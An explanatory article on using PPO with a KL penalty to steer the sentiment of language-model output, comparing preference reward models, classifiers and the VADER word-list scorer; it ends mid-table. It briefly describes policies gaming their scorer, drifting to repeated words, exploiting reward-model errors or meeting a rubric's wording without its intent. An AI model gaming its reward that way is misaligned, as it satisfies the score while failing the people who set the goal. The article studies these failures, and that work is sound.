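# Learned reward models and rule-based scorers for steering the sentiment of generated text

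## How reinforcement learning changes the sentiment of generated text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, and repeats. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it produces and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. To change the sentiment of generated text, the model, or policy, continues an opening, and a scorer gives the result a number that is higher for more positive text. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that positive continuations become more common. Reversing the sign of the score makes negative continuations more common instead.

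The opening text may be the first words of a film review, which the policy can complete as praise or complaint, or a passage of fiction. In one passage used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The base language model, before reinforcement learning, continued with neutral dialogue in which one of the visitors introduces herself and a friend. In one continuation from the trained policy, the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them".

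### One training step

Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* contains the code for the film-review version. Each training step takes 256 real reviews and keeps only the first few tokens of each. The policy, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, then samples a short continuation for each one.

A sentiment classifier then scores the opening and the continuation as a single text. The score is about 2.6 for "this movie was really good!!" and about −2.7 when "bad" replaces "good".

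If this score were the whole reward, the policy could drift towards anything that the scorer happens to rate highly, whether or not it is English. Ziegler and colleagues removed the safeguard once to see, and got strings such as "easily easily easily" in reply to a sentence about love. The safeguard is a KL penalty. A frozen copy of the base model computes how probable the same continuation would have been before training, and the program subtracts a charge for the difference:

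R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the opening, y is the continuation, and r(x,y) is the score. The probability of writing y after x is π(y|x) for the current policy and ρ(y|x) for the base model. The logarithm is natural, β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty, and R(x,y) is the reward that training tries to raise. If the policy has become four times as likely as the base model to write some continuation, the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.2, the tutorial's starting value, the penalty is about 0.28. If the policy has become less likely than the base model to write a continuation, the penalty is negative and raises the reward slightly. The average log ratio over the policy's own continuations is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the base model.

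Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the scorer is reliable. In their fiction task, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only the mood of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The step ends with an update to the policy, which is difficult because a single score doesn't show which of a dozen tokens were good choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program spreads the KL penalty over the tokens but adds the score only at the end of the completion. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) handles this with a second output on the policy network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If the reward turns out higher than predicted after the policy picks "wonderful",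 the token has a positive advantage and PPO raises its probability in that context, and if the reward turns out lower, PPO reduces that probability.

PPO also limits the size of each change through clipping. In the tutorial's settings, once a well-scoring token has become 20 percent more probable than it was when the policy sampled it, raising its probability further on that batch doesn't improve the objective. Clipping limits change only relative to the policy's previous version, so over many steps the policy could still move any distance from the base model. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing divergence from the base model itself. Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, justify this choice by assuming that the base model is already close to the desired one and that a policy that strays from it may get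 undeservedly high scores for unusual text.

Most of the sentiment experiments use PPO, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) still describes as the canonical algorithm for this kind of training. It has newer competitors, including GRPO, which drops the reward prediction and instead compares several continuations of the same opening.

The tutorial repeats the step about eighty times, which takes roughly two hours on a single graphics processor. After training, the mean score on 16 openings rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. The shift is large, but the sample is small and the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result.

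### How far the penalty lets the policy move

For any given β, one policy earns the highest average penalized reward, and its form is simple:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each continuation by exp(score/β), then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to one. The average of R equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution. Since that divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, the average of R is highest when the policy matches the distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives from this formula a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

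As an example of the formula, suppose the base model can end a story in only two ways, with a neutral ending that has probability 0.9 and a scorer value of 0, or a happy ending that has probability 0.1 and a scorer value of 1. With β = 0.5, the neutral ending keeps its weight of 0.9, and the happy ending gets a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total weight of 1.64 gives the happy ending a probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the happy ending's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability is over 0.999.

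The best policy under β = 0.5 still writes the neutral ending more than half the time. A policy that wrote only happy endings would score 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15, for a net reward of −0.15. The untouched base model gets 0.10, and the best policy, with 45 percent happy endings, gets about 0.25.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper about image generators, restates a general rule behind these numbers. When the score is either 0 or 1, the best policy raises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by exactly 1/β on every prompt. With β = 0.5, the increase is 2, which raises an ending's probability from 0.1 to 0.45 and would raise one from 0.5 to 0.88.

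The score and β enter the formula only as a ratio, so the effect of a given β depends on the scorer's scale. If a scorer runs from −1 to 1 and β is 0.2, the best policy can favour the most positive text over the most negative by a factor of at most e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the base model. The tutorial's classifier scores its two example sentences 5.3 apart, which gives a factor of about 300 billion at the same β. Changing the scorer without adjusting β therefore also changes how strongly training favours high-scoring text. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this by rescaling their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's outputs.

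They also found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, depending on the random seed. So in some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically to reach it. For sentiment on fiction the target was 10 nats, which is a large shift from the base model. A policy that reached 10 nats purely by discarding some of the base model's outputs would keep about one continuation in 22,000.

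The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, whatever the value of β, so a continuation with zero probability stays at zero, and one that the model almost never writes needs a very large multiplier to become likely. Sentiment suits this kind of training because base models already write cheerful sentences often. Padula and Soemers got the expected gains on film reviews but only limited success on simple sums and on writing rules for board games. They suggest that direct reinforcement learning may suit relatively minor changes better than learning new tasks.

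The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that PPO only approximates the best policy. Nobody can compute the sum in the formula exactly, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows around 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their PPO policies still fell well short of this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at small divergences, because at large ones the continuations that matter are too rare to appear in a sample.

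### Three kinds of scorer

Nothing in the training loop depends on where r(x,y) comes from. The experiments draw it from three sources.

A preference reward model is trained on people's choices between outputs of a language model. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, labelers saw a passage of fiction with four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers then trained a neural network to give the picked continuation the highest score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Reinforcement learning uses that number as the reward, just as it uses points when applied to a game.

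A sentiment classifier is also a neural network, but it learns from texts already labeled positive or negative, usually reviews. The tutorial uses DistilBERT, a compact network, trained on film reviews. Ziegler and colleagues trained their own classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log-odds as the reward. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they keep rising even when the probability of "positive" is near 1 and can barely increase.

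A rule-based scorer requires no training. VADER, from 2014, looks up each word in a list of words that people rated for sentiment, adjusts the total using hand-written rules for things like negation, and returns a score between −1 and 1.

Preference reward models and sentiment classifiers are both learned, but from different data. A preference reward model learns from choices between a model's outputs, which people can make on the task at hand. A classifier learns from labels on texts that people wrote, often for some other purpose, and its training data may include no machine-written text. A preference reward model can also be trained without people making the choices. In a test of their method, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with the Amazon classifier, always chose the continuation it scored highest, and fitted a reward model to these choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices,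 the policy did nearly as well on the classifier's score as when they trained it on that score directly. Such a reward model reproduces the classifier's notion of sentiment and includes no human judgement of the generated text.

When the scorer is a preference reward model, the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training on VADER uses the same procedure without the human feedback. Padula and Soemers replaced DistilBERT with VADER in Hugging Face's RLHF library, and the scores of GPT-2 and the somewhat larger Pythia 410M rose steadily with either scorer. Nobody judged the policy's outputs in those runs. People contributed to the VADER reward only by rating the words in its word list, long before the scored text was generated.

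### The two test beds

Most of the experiments use either IMDb, a set of 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative, or BookCorpus, a collection of fiction. The tutorial and the 2019 experiments use these collections differently.

| | IMDb reviews | BookCorpus excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Hugging Face | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Opening | 2 to 8 tokens | 32 to 64 tokens |
| Continuation | 4 to 16 tokens | 24 tokens |
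| Base model | GPT-2 small, after further training on IMDb | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (124 million in some runs), after further training on BookCorpus |
| Scorer | DistilBERT classifier | Preference reward model or Amazon-review classifier |
| Continuations sampled in training | About 20,000 | 2 million |

Reviews are easier to score for sentiment than fiction. A reviewer states an opinion, usually in explicit terms, and the DistilBERT classifier was trained on the same kind of text that the policy writes. In fiction, the mood may come from events. The 2019 labelers were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as what the events implied.

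Generating positive film reviews is a small task with no pressing practical use, but it suits research because it takes little compute and the true reward is known. No program can compute the true quality of a helpful answer or a summary, so researchers have to ask people or use a stand-in for them. On IMDb, Rafailov and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as the true reward. This let them plot how much reward each method obtained at each KL divergence over 22 training runs. Their own method obtained more than PPO did, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Researchers still use the reviews in this way. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) combined the tutorial's DistilBERT classifier with a score for brevity to imitate a group of users with its own tastes, and Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, used IMDb to test which pairs of outputs are most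 worth labelling.

An experiment that treats the classifier's score as the true sentiment can show that one algorithm raises the score more efficiently than another. It cannot reveal faults in the classifier, which limits its use for comparing scorers. People have to read the output to determine whether a higher score means a happier text. Of the IMDb and BookCorpus experiments described here, only the 2019 study had readers evaluate sentiment.

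## The case for a reward model trained on human choices

The argument for preference reward models starts from the fact that most people can tell which of several story endings is the happiest, but nobody has a formula for it. Ziegler and colleagues aimed their method at tasks where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". Earlier researchers had trained summarizers on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. One group concluded that optimizing such a metric alone can make the summaries worse.

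The alternative is RLHF, which learns the reward from people's choices. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list dozens of faults in RLHF. They also credit it with letting people communicate a goal without writing a reward function, and they think it can reduce reward gaming compared with hand-written proxies for that goal. Labelers also need little skill, since someone who couldn't write a decent paragraph of fiction can still pick the most cheerful of four.

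Proponents also argue that people should judge the model's own outputs. A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it learned from, but during policy training it has to score whatever the policy writes. Training it on people's choices between the base model's continuations gives it examples similar to what the policy writes at first. If the policy's outputs later become very different, researchers can collect new choices between them.

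### From choices to a score

In the 2019 experiment, labelers chose among four continuations instead of two, so reading each opening once let them compare more options. The reward model started as a copy of the base model because scoring text requires language understanding. An extra layer produces the score as a weighted sum of the numbers that the network computes at the end of the text, with weights that start out random.

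Training treats the scores as a prediction of the labeler's choice. The softmax function turns the four scores into probabilities, and the loss is small when the chosen continuation, y_b, had a high probability:

P(b) = exp( r(x,y_b) ) / Σᵢ exp( r(x,yᵢ) )

loss = −log P(b)

(The formula in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign, without which training would push the chosen continuation's score down.)

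Suppose a woman in a story opens a letter, and a half-trained reward model scores four continuations as shown below. The labeler picks the last one.

| Continuation | Score | exp(score) | Predicted probability | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She read it twice and put it in a drawer. | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.207 | −0.01 |
| "Wonderful, just wonderful," she said bitterly. | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.461 | 0.54 |
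| Her brother was dead. | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.103 | −0.60 |
| Her brother was alive and on his way home. | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.229 | 1.07 |

The loss is −log 0.229, or about 1.47. A model that gave all four the same score would have a slightly lower loss of log 4 ≈ 1.39. A training step raises the chosen score in proportion to 1 − 0.229 = 0.771 and lowers each of the others in proportion to its predicted probability. The score of the bitter "wonderful" falls furthest because the model had wrongly given it the highest probability. With a step size of 1, the probability of the labeler's choice rises to 0.47 and the loss falls to 0.75.

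Training adjusts the reward model's weights rather than individual scores, so the scores of similar texts change too. From thousands of human choices, the model can learn that a brother's return is good news even when the sentence contains no cheerful word.

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The probability that a labeler prefers one text to another then depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores. A difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring text, and a difference of 2 gives an 88 percent chance.

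The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value of such a reward has no probabilistic meaning. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores, which gives them a fixed zero and unit, so a score of 2 means that a continuation is two standard deviations happier than the base model's average.

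Rescaling the scores changes the best policy, as changing β would, but adding a constant to every score doesn't, because the constant cancels when the policy's formula divides by the total weight. The zero point still mattered in practice because the researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. That reward is one standard deviation below average only if the average is 0.

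### Why labelers choose and don't rate

An earlier version of the experiment asked labelers to rate each continuation from 1 to 10. Ratings in principle carry more information than choices, but two careful labelers would use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's numbers into another's. Many ratings bunched at values like 7 and 8, so a careless worker could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the policy's changing output. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, and the researchers switched to them.

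Choices don't record how much better one text is than another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while option B is worth 10 but the evaluator overlooks its value 60 percent of the time and sees it as worth 0. A wins most comparisons, even though B's average rating would be 4 and A's would be 1. In fiction, A might be a character who smiles and B a piece of good news that many labelers skim past, in which case a reward model trained on choices would favour the smile.

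Some developers have tried to put the lost information back. According to Lambert, Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2, so that strongly preferred answers had to outscore the rejected ones by more, and dropped it for Llama 3 after the improvements shrank at larger scale.

### The sentiment experiment

The main test used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on fiction. Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, worked from written instructions and about 50 examples that the researchers had labeled. One instruction was to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

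The leading version used 5,000 human choices, all between continuations from the base model. The reward model trained on them once, in batches of eight, for about 600 updates. PPO then trained the policy with the KL target of 10 nats. The reward model scored two million continuations, compared with the roughly 20,000 that people had looked at.

To compare two policies, the researchers took 1,024 excerpts from the test set and sampled two continuations from each policy for every excerpt. Three labelers saw the four continuations in random order and each chose the best. The policy chosen by the majority of labelers won that excerpt.

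| Opponent of the policy trained on 5,000 choices | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 88% | 12% |
| Policy trained on the Amazon-review classifier | 77% | 23% |
| Policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 52% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 choices collected online | 50% | 50% |

The paper's introduction reports an 86 percent win rate over the base model but does not specify the style. That figure matches the result of a parallel experiment on vividly descriptive text. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports 88 percent for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness.

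With 1,024 excerpts, the choice of excerpts alone produces a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the last two rows show no detectable difference. Training adds a larger uncertainty because its results can change with the random seed. The researchers had no estimate of this variation, so they left error bars off their plot of these evaluations. A gap as wide as 88 to 12 is unlikely to be due to the seed, but a difference of a few points could be.

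Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 choices performed about equally well, and performance fell off below 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues still conclude that 2,500 choices are enough for good sentiment results compared with the base model. Such small numbers are plausible because language models already represent sentiment before they are trained on labeled data. The paper cites earlier work in which a model trained only to generate text learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. On this account, the choices mostly teach the reward model which of its existing features to use.

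Online collection didn't help either. Labelers kept judging the current policy's outputs during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This made a clear difference for summarization, but for sentiment the judgments of the base model's outputs were enough. The experiment therefore supports asking people to judge machine-written fiction, but gives no reason to keep asking as the policy changes, at least up to 10 nats.

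### What the 77 percent result compares

Only one of the four results, the win over the classifier-trained policy, is evidence about which scorer to use. The 88 percent result shows that the policy produced happier text than an untrained model, but training on almost any sensible sentiment score might have done the same.

The Amazon-review classifier used to train the losing policy was also a learned scorer, and no policy in the experiment trained on a word list or hand-written rules. The 77 percent result is therefore not evidence that learned rewards beat programmed ones.

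Even as a comparison of two learned scorers, the experiment leaves several explanations open. The classifier was trained on product reviews, whereas the task was fiction, and its labels recorded satisfaction with a purchase, not the mood of a scene. It was also much smaller, with 6 layers against the reward model's 36. The labelers were told to reject offensive text, a rule the review labels did not reflect. The paper gives the 10-nat target only for the sentiment task as a whole, with no separate figure for the losing policy. If that policy stayed closer to the base model, it had less room to shift toward happier text.

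The published samples suggest that the mismatch between reviews and fiction mattered. After a passage in which a woman rises calmly to face a man called Gunnar, the classifier-trained policy wrote "I love this. I love this whole room." After a remark about a local politician, it wrote "I love that story. You should read it again." Both sound like something a satisfied customer might write. The policy trained on human choices often made its characters smile. Seven of its nine published continuations contain a smile, compared with two of nine for the classifier-trained policy and none for the base model. Nine samples per policy, from three excerpts, are too few to measure the effect, but they fit the idea that each policy picked up habits from the text and the human judgments used to train its scorer.

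The other weakness is that the judges came from the same pool of labelers that supplied the training choices, which the researchers acknowledged. Casper and colleagues point out that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in the two are correlated. If Scale's labelers liked smiling characters more than other readers do, the reward model would have learned this preference and the judges would have rewarded it, an advantage the classifier did not have.

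There is still good evidence for the narrower claim that judgments made on the task itself work better than judgments borrowed from another task, by the standards of the people who judged the task. By the same reasoning, VADER should also do worse, because its raters scored words and never saw a continuation, but this is only a prediction. A general word list could carry over to fiction better than a classifier trained only on product reviews, and the 2019 experiment doesn't show whether it does.

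### What the choices cost

Five thousand choices is a modest number, but collecting them took more human work than the count suggests. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. The 5,000 excludes the answers to these test questions and the discarded work. Ziegler and colleagues say that in a short training run this uncounted work can easily exceed the labels they count, though a team can spread it over several tasks by keeping the good workers.

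Evaluation took more human labels than training. Each comparison between two policies needed three judgments on each of 1,024 excerpts, or 3,072 in all, so the four sentiment comparisons needed 12,288. A scorer that needed no human labels would have saved the 5,000 training choices but none of the evaluation labels, because finding out whether readers think the text is happier requires asking them, whichever reward was used.

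Labelers often picked different continuations as the happiest, and so did the researchers when they tried the task. Honest disagreement and carelessness look alike in the data, which makes careless workers hard to catch. Disagreement also affects what the reward model learns. The standard loss treats differences between people as noise around a shared preference, so if 60 percent of labelers find wry humour cheerful and 40 percent find it sour, the model learns to give it a slightly higher score. Casper and colleagues object that this lets the majority's preferences override those of groups with different tastes.

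The last drawback of a preference reward model is that its score is hard to interpret. A reader can trace a VADER score back to particular words, but a reward model computes its single number from hundreds of millions of weights. A bug in the 2019 experiments showed that this score can reflect more than sentiment. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward low scores while keeping its language natural. Whatever the opening, the policy wrote sexually explicit text rather than gloomy fiction, because the instruction about offensive content had given such text the lowest scores.

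Researchers can study a reward model by looking only at the scores it gives. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, fed ten open reward models every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models built for similar purposes gave quite different scores. The scores also shifted with the wording of the question, and the models overvalued common tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these differences to the underlying language model. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, kept different value biases even when trained on the same preference data.

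If a sentiment scorer is trained on a few thousand human choices, those choices only weakly constrain its score when the policy writes something unlike anything the labelers saw. The score then probably depends more on associations that the base model formed in pretraining.

### Preference reward models in 2025 and 2026

The basic design has changed little since 2019. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes reward models that output a single number as still the standard source of reward in RLHF, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that the Bradley-Terry loss dominates current practice. These models mostly score a chatbot's answers for qualities like helpfulness, correctness and safety, and sentiment is at most a small part of the score.

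In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers and trained on 26 million of them, about 5,000 times as many comparisons as the sentiment experiment used. People couldn't label that many, so language models did some of the labeling. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small set with the help of search engines and language models, and language models used the checked pairs as examples to label more. This stage ran for eight rounds, each focused on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong, and produced about a million pairs. The second stage added tens of millions more from public collections, which language models and the reward model filtered without human supervision.

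Most of the 26 million pairs therefore carry no human label, so "trained on human choices" describes the resulting models only loosely. The models still perform well on tests of agreement with human choices and correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 70.9, about the same as GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024, used as a judge. Liu and colleagues credit the quality of the data, since changes to the loss function had brought no consistent gains in the earlier models they examined. They also caution against trusting any one benchmark. As reward models' scores on RewardBench, the most widely used test, rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on other tests sometimes rose, but sometimes fell or stayed the same.

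Other developers have dropped the single-number reward model because it needs so much human labeling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, cites the "extensive human annotation" that single-number models need. DeepSeek replaced them with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an output in words before scoring it. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek says that this gives better results with very few human annotations, but because the policy supplies its own reward, the claim needs outside checks before anyone relies on it.

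According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), reward models that output a single number lead the main benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and superficial features can bias them. The paper adds that generative reward models produce explanations, but their verdicts are less consistent. Lambert also finds that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model tests.

Developers often guide a generative judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the usual reward as a weighted sum of the judge's separate scores for each criterion, with fixed weights. The instructions on mood and offensive content that Scale's labelers received in 2019 would make an adequate rubric for sentiment, and a modern language model could apply them to all two million continuations without human labelers.

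Such a scorer would still use a learned model to interpret the text, but it would bring back the hand-written criteria that learned rewards were meant to avoid. Its output would be easier to inspect than a bare score, since anyone could see which criterion a continuation had met. But Shan and Shao warn that criteria written in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a policy can learn to satisfy their wording without producing what their writers intended.

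## The case for a rule-based scorer

A rule-based scorer is a program that computes a score from explicit criteria, so unlike a rubric, it doesn't need a language model to interpret it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, argues for such rewards in general because a program gives the same text the same score every time, instantly and with very little compute. Researchers also know exactly what the program computes, so they can work out what they are training the model to do. A learned reward model only approximates what they want, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

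For sentiment, the clearest advantage of a rule-based scorer is that it reduces the need for human labels. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices for positive fiction and would have needed new ones for another task, while VADER needs none for either. VADER also uses almost no compute, but this matters less because a learned scorer adds only one network to those that training already runs.

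A rule-based scorer always gives the same text the same score, whereas people, and language models that write out a judgment, can change their verdicts between attempts. This is not an advantage over an ordinary reward model, which is just as consistent once trained. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a language model trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek had an older model judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the verdicts.

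A rule-based scorer's larger advantage over a reward model is that anyone can read its rules, work out the score for any sentence by hand, and change the rules.

### How VADER computes a score

For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) started with more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons, slang terms and abbreviations such as LOL. Ten people rated each candidate out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers kept the roughly 7,500 candidates whose average wasn't zero and on which the raters broadly agreed. A word's value is its average rating, which is 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

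The raters were online workers who had passed a reading test and a practice session. They were asked to give the rating that "most other people" would choose, because in pilot tests this wording had brought the ratings closer together without much changing the average. They earned 25 cents for a batch of 25 items and another 25 cents if they mostly matched the group. At those rates, the whole list cost Hutto and Gilbert a little over $2,000 in wages, not counting discarded work. Others have since used it for free.

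To develop the rules, two experts studied 800 strongly positive or negative tweets and identified five cues that change the strength or direction of sentiment. The researchers then rewrote 30 tweets in controlled ways, for example by adding an exclamation mark, and had 30 people rate the results. Putting a word in capitals shifted the average rating by 0.733 points, and adding an intensifier such as "extremely" shifted it by 0.293.

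The table lists the rules in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues), the copy of VADER in a popular Python library. Padula and Soemers used this copy as their reward.

| Cue | Effect |
|---|---|
| Intensifier ("very", "extremely") up to three words earlier | Moves the word's value up to 0.293 further from zero |
| Softener ("slightly", "somewhat") up to three words earlier | Moves the word's value up to 0.293 towards zero |
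| Word in capitals, when other words are not | Moves its value 0.733 further from zero |
| Negation ("not", "never", "isn't") up to three words earlier | Multiplies the word's value by −0.74 |
| "But" | Halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Each of the first four moves the total 0.292 further from zero |

Not all of these numbers come straight from the ratings. In the experiment, the first exclamation mark added 0.291 points, the second 0.215 and the third 0.208, but the program gives all three the same weight. The 2014 paper does not report measuring the −0.74 for negation.

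The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total s, then squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

This formula is in the code but not in the paper. A comment in the code explains the 15 only as something that "approximates the max expected value". VaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, the documentation for the standalone version, calls the result the compound score and suggests labelling a text positive from 0.5 upwards, whereas Hutto and Gilbert used a threshold of 0.05. The difference would affect classification but not reinforcement learning, which uses the score itself.

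| Text | Total s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| The food here is GREAT! | 3.1 + 0.733 + 0.292 = 4.125 | 0.73 |
| not great | 3.1 × −0.74 = −2.294 | −0.51 |
| great great great great great | 15.5 | 0.97 |
| The food here is great, but the service is horrible. | 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2 | −0.49 |

In the last example, the rule for "but" changes the sign of the score. Without it, the total would be 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6 and the score about 0.15. Because of the squeeze, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The first "great" adds 0.62 to the score, and the next four add 0.35 in total. This weakens the incentive to stuff a text with positive words but doesn't remove it.

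### Finding and fixing faults

Hutto and Gilbert illustrate negation with the sentence "The food here isn't really all that great", but working through the code by hand shows that VADER gets it wrong. The program checks for negation only in the three words before "great", and "isn't" is the fourth word back. "Really" is one of those three words and counts as an intensifier, so the sentence scores 0.66, higher than "great" alone. According to the paper, a three-word window covers nearly 90 percent of negations.

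Other faults are as easy to trace. "No" has a value of −1.2 in the word list but isn't on the program's list of negating words, so "no good" gets 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7 and a slightly positive score of 0.18. The library's copy also has a bug with repeated words. It finds each word's position by searching for the word's first occurrence, so every repeat is scored in the context of the first. In "The food was great, the service was not great", the program counts both uses of "great" as praise and gives a score of 0.85, when applying the negation would give 0.20.

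These are basic mistakes, but a programmer could fix each one in a few lines, rerun a set of test sentences and know which kinds of text the change affects. To correct a similar mistake in a preference reward model, researchers would have to collect more choices and retrain, and they couldn't predict which other scores would change. How often VADER's faults matter isn't clear from the code, though, because it depends on how people write. Measuring it requires comparing VADER's scores with readers' judgments.

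A program that can score any piece of text with little computation can also help PPO credit individual words, because the reward need not be a single score at the end. With VADER, a trainer could score the text after every word and use the change in score as that word's reward. In the restaurant sentence, "great" would receive 0.62, "but" would receive −0.25 because it halves the praise before it, and "horrible" would receive −0.87. Every other word would receive zero. Apart from rounding, these rewards add up to the final score of −0.49, so only the timing of the reward changes, not the total.

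The same subtraction works with a learned scorer, but it takes a network pass for every word and relies on scores for unfinished sentences, which the scorer may never have seen in training. The two sentiment experiments that used VADER's word list as reward gave each text a single score, so they did not test the idea.

### A reward made only of word values

Padula and Soemers used the full program, with its rules. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used the word list alone. They trained three small open models, with 70, 125 and 160 million parameters, to continue IMDb reviews. The reward for a text y, including the opening, was

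r(y) = (1/5) · Σ V(w), limited to the range from −10 to 10

where V(w) is VADER's value for the word w and the sum covers every word in the text. A single "great" earns 3.1/5 = 0.62, which matches its VADER score only by coincidence.

PPO training collapsed without the limits. Marks and colleagues don't explain why, but a plain sum has no upper bound, so a policy that repeats positive words can get ever larger rewards, which probably destabilized the updates. Ordinary reviews rarely come near the limit, since reaching 10 takes a net total of 50 points, or about seventeen uses of "great".

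This reward omits all the rules in the table above, including negation. "Not great" scores 0.62, the same as "great", whereas VADER gives it −0.51. The restaurant sentence scores 0.12 because the praise outweighs the complaint. Five uses of "great" score 3.1, five times as much as one, because the reward does not compress the sum.

Because the reward is so simple, the formula for the best policy gives exact predictions about what training should do. Marks and colleagues set β to 0.5, so each "great" multiplies a continuation's weight by exp(0.62/0.5), or about 3.5. If two continuations differ only in that one has "great" where the other has "good", training should multiply the probability of the first relative to the second by about 1.6. Continuations with "not great" gain as much as those with "great", but the policy should still write more praise than complaint if the base model already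 uses "great" mostly in favourable sentences. A comparable calculation for a preference reward model would require running it on the sentences.

After training, the three models earned average rewards between 1.43 and 2.07 on 1,000 continuations. The paper doesn't give the averages before training, so these figures don't show how much the reward changed the text.

### What the models learned from the word values

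The experiment was mainly meant to test whether the models had learned the values behind the reward. A word list suits this question because the right answer for each word is known. Marks and colleagues looked for the values with probes, small models trained to predict something from a network's internal activations.

The researchers took the five layers that had changed most during training and condensed their activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation using only a few features. They then took IMDb sentences containing a word from VADER's list and replaced that word with positive, neutral and negative alternatives, as in "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to measure how strongly positive "great" had become. Distances can't be negative, so they added a minus sign to those for negative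 words. They trained a linear regression to predict these signed distances, then rescaled its predictions and compared them with VADER's values.

| Model | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125m | 76% | 84% | 0.023 | 0.48 |
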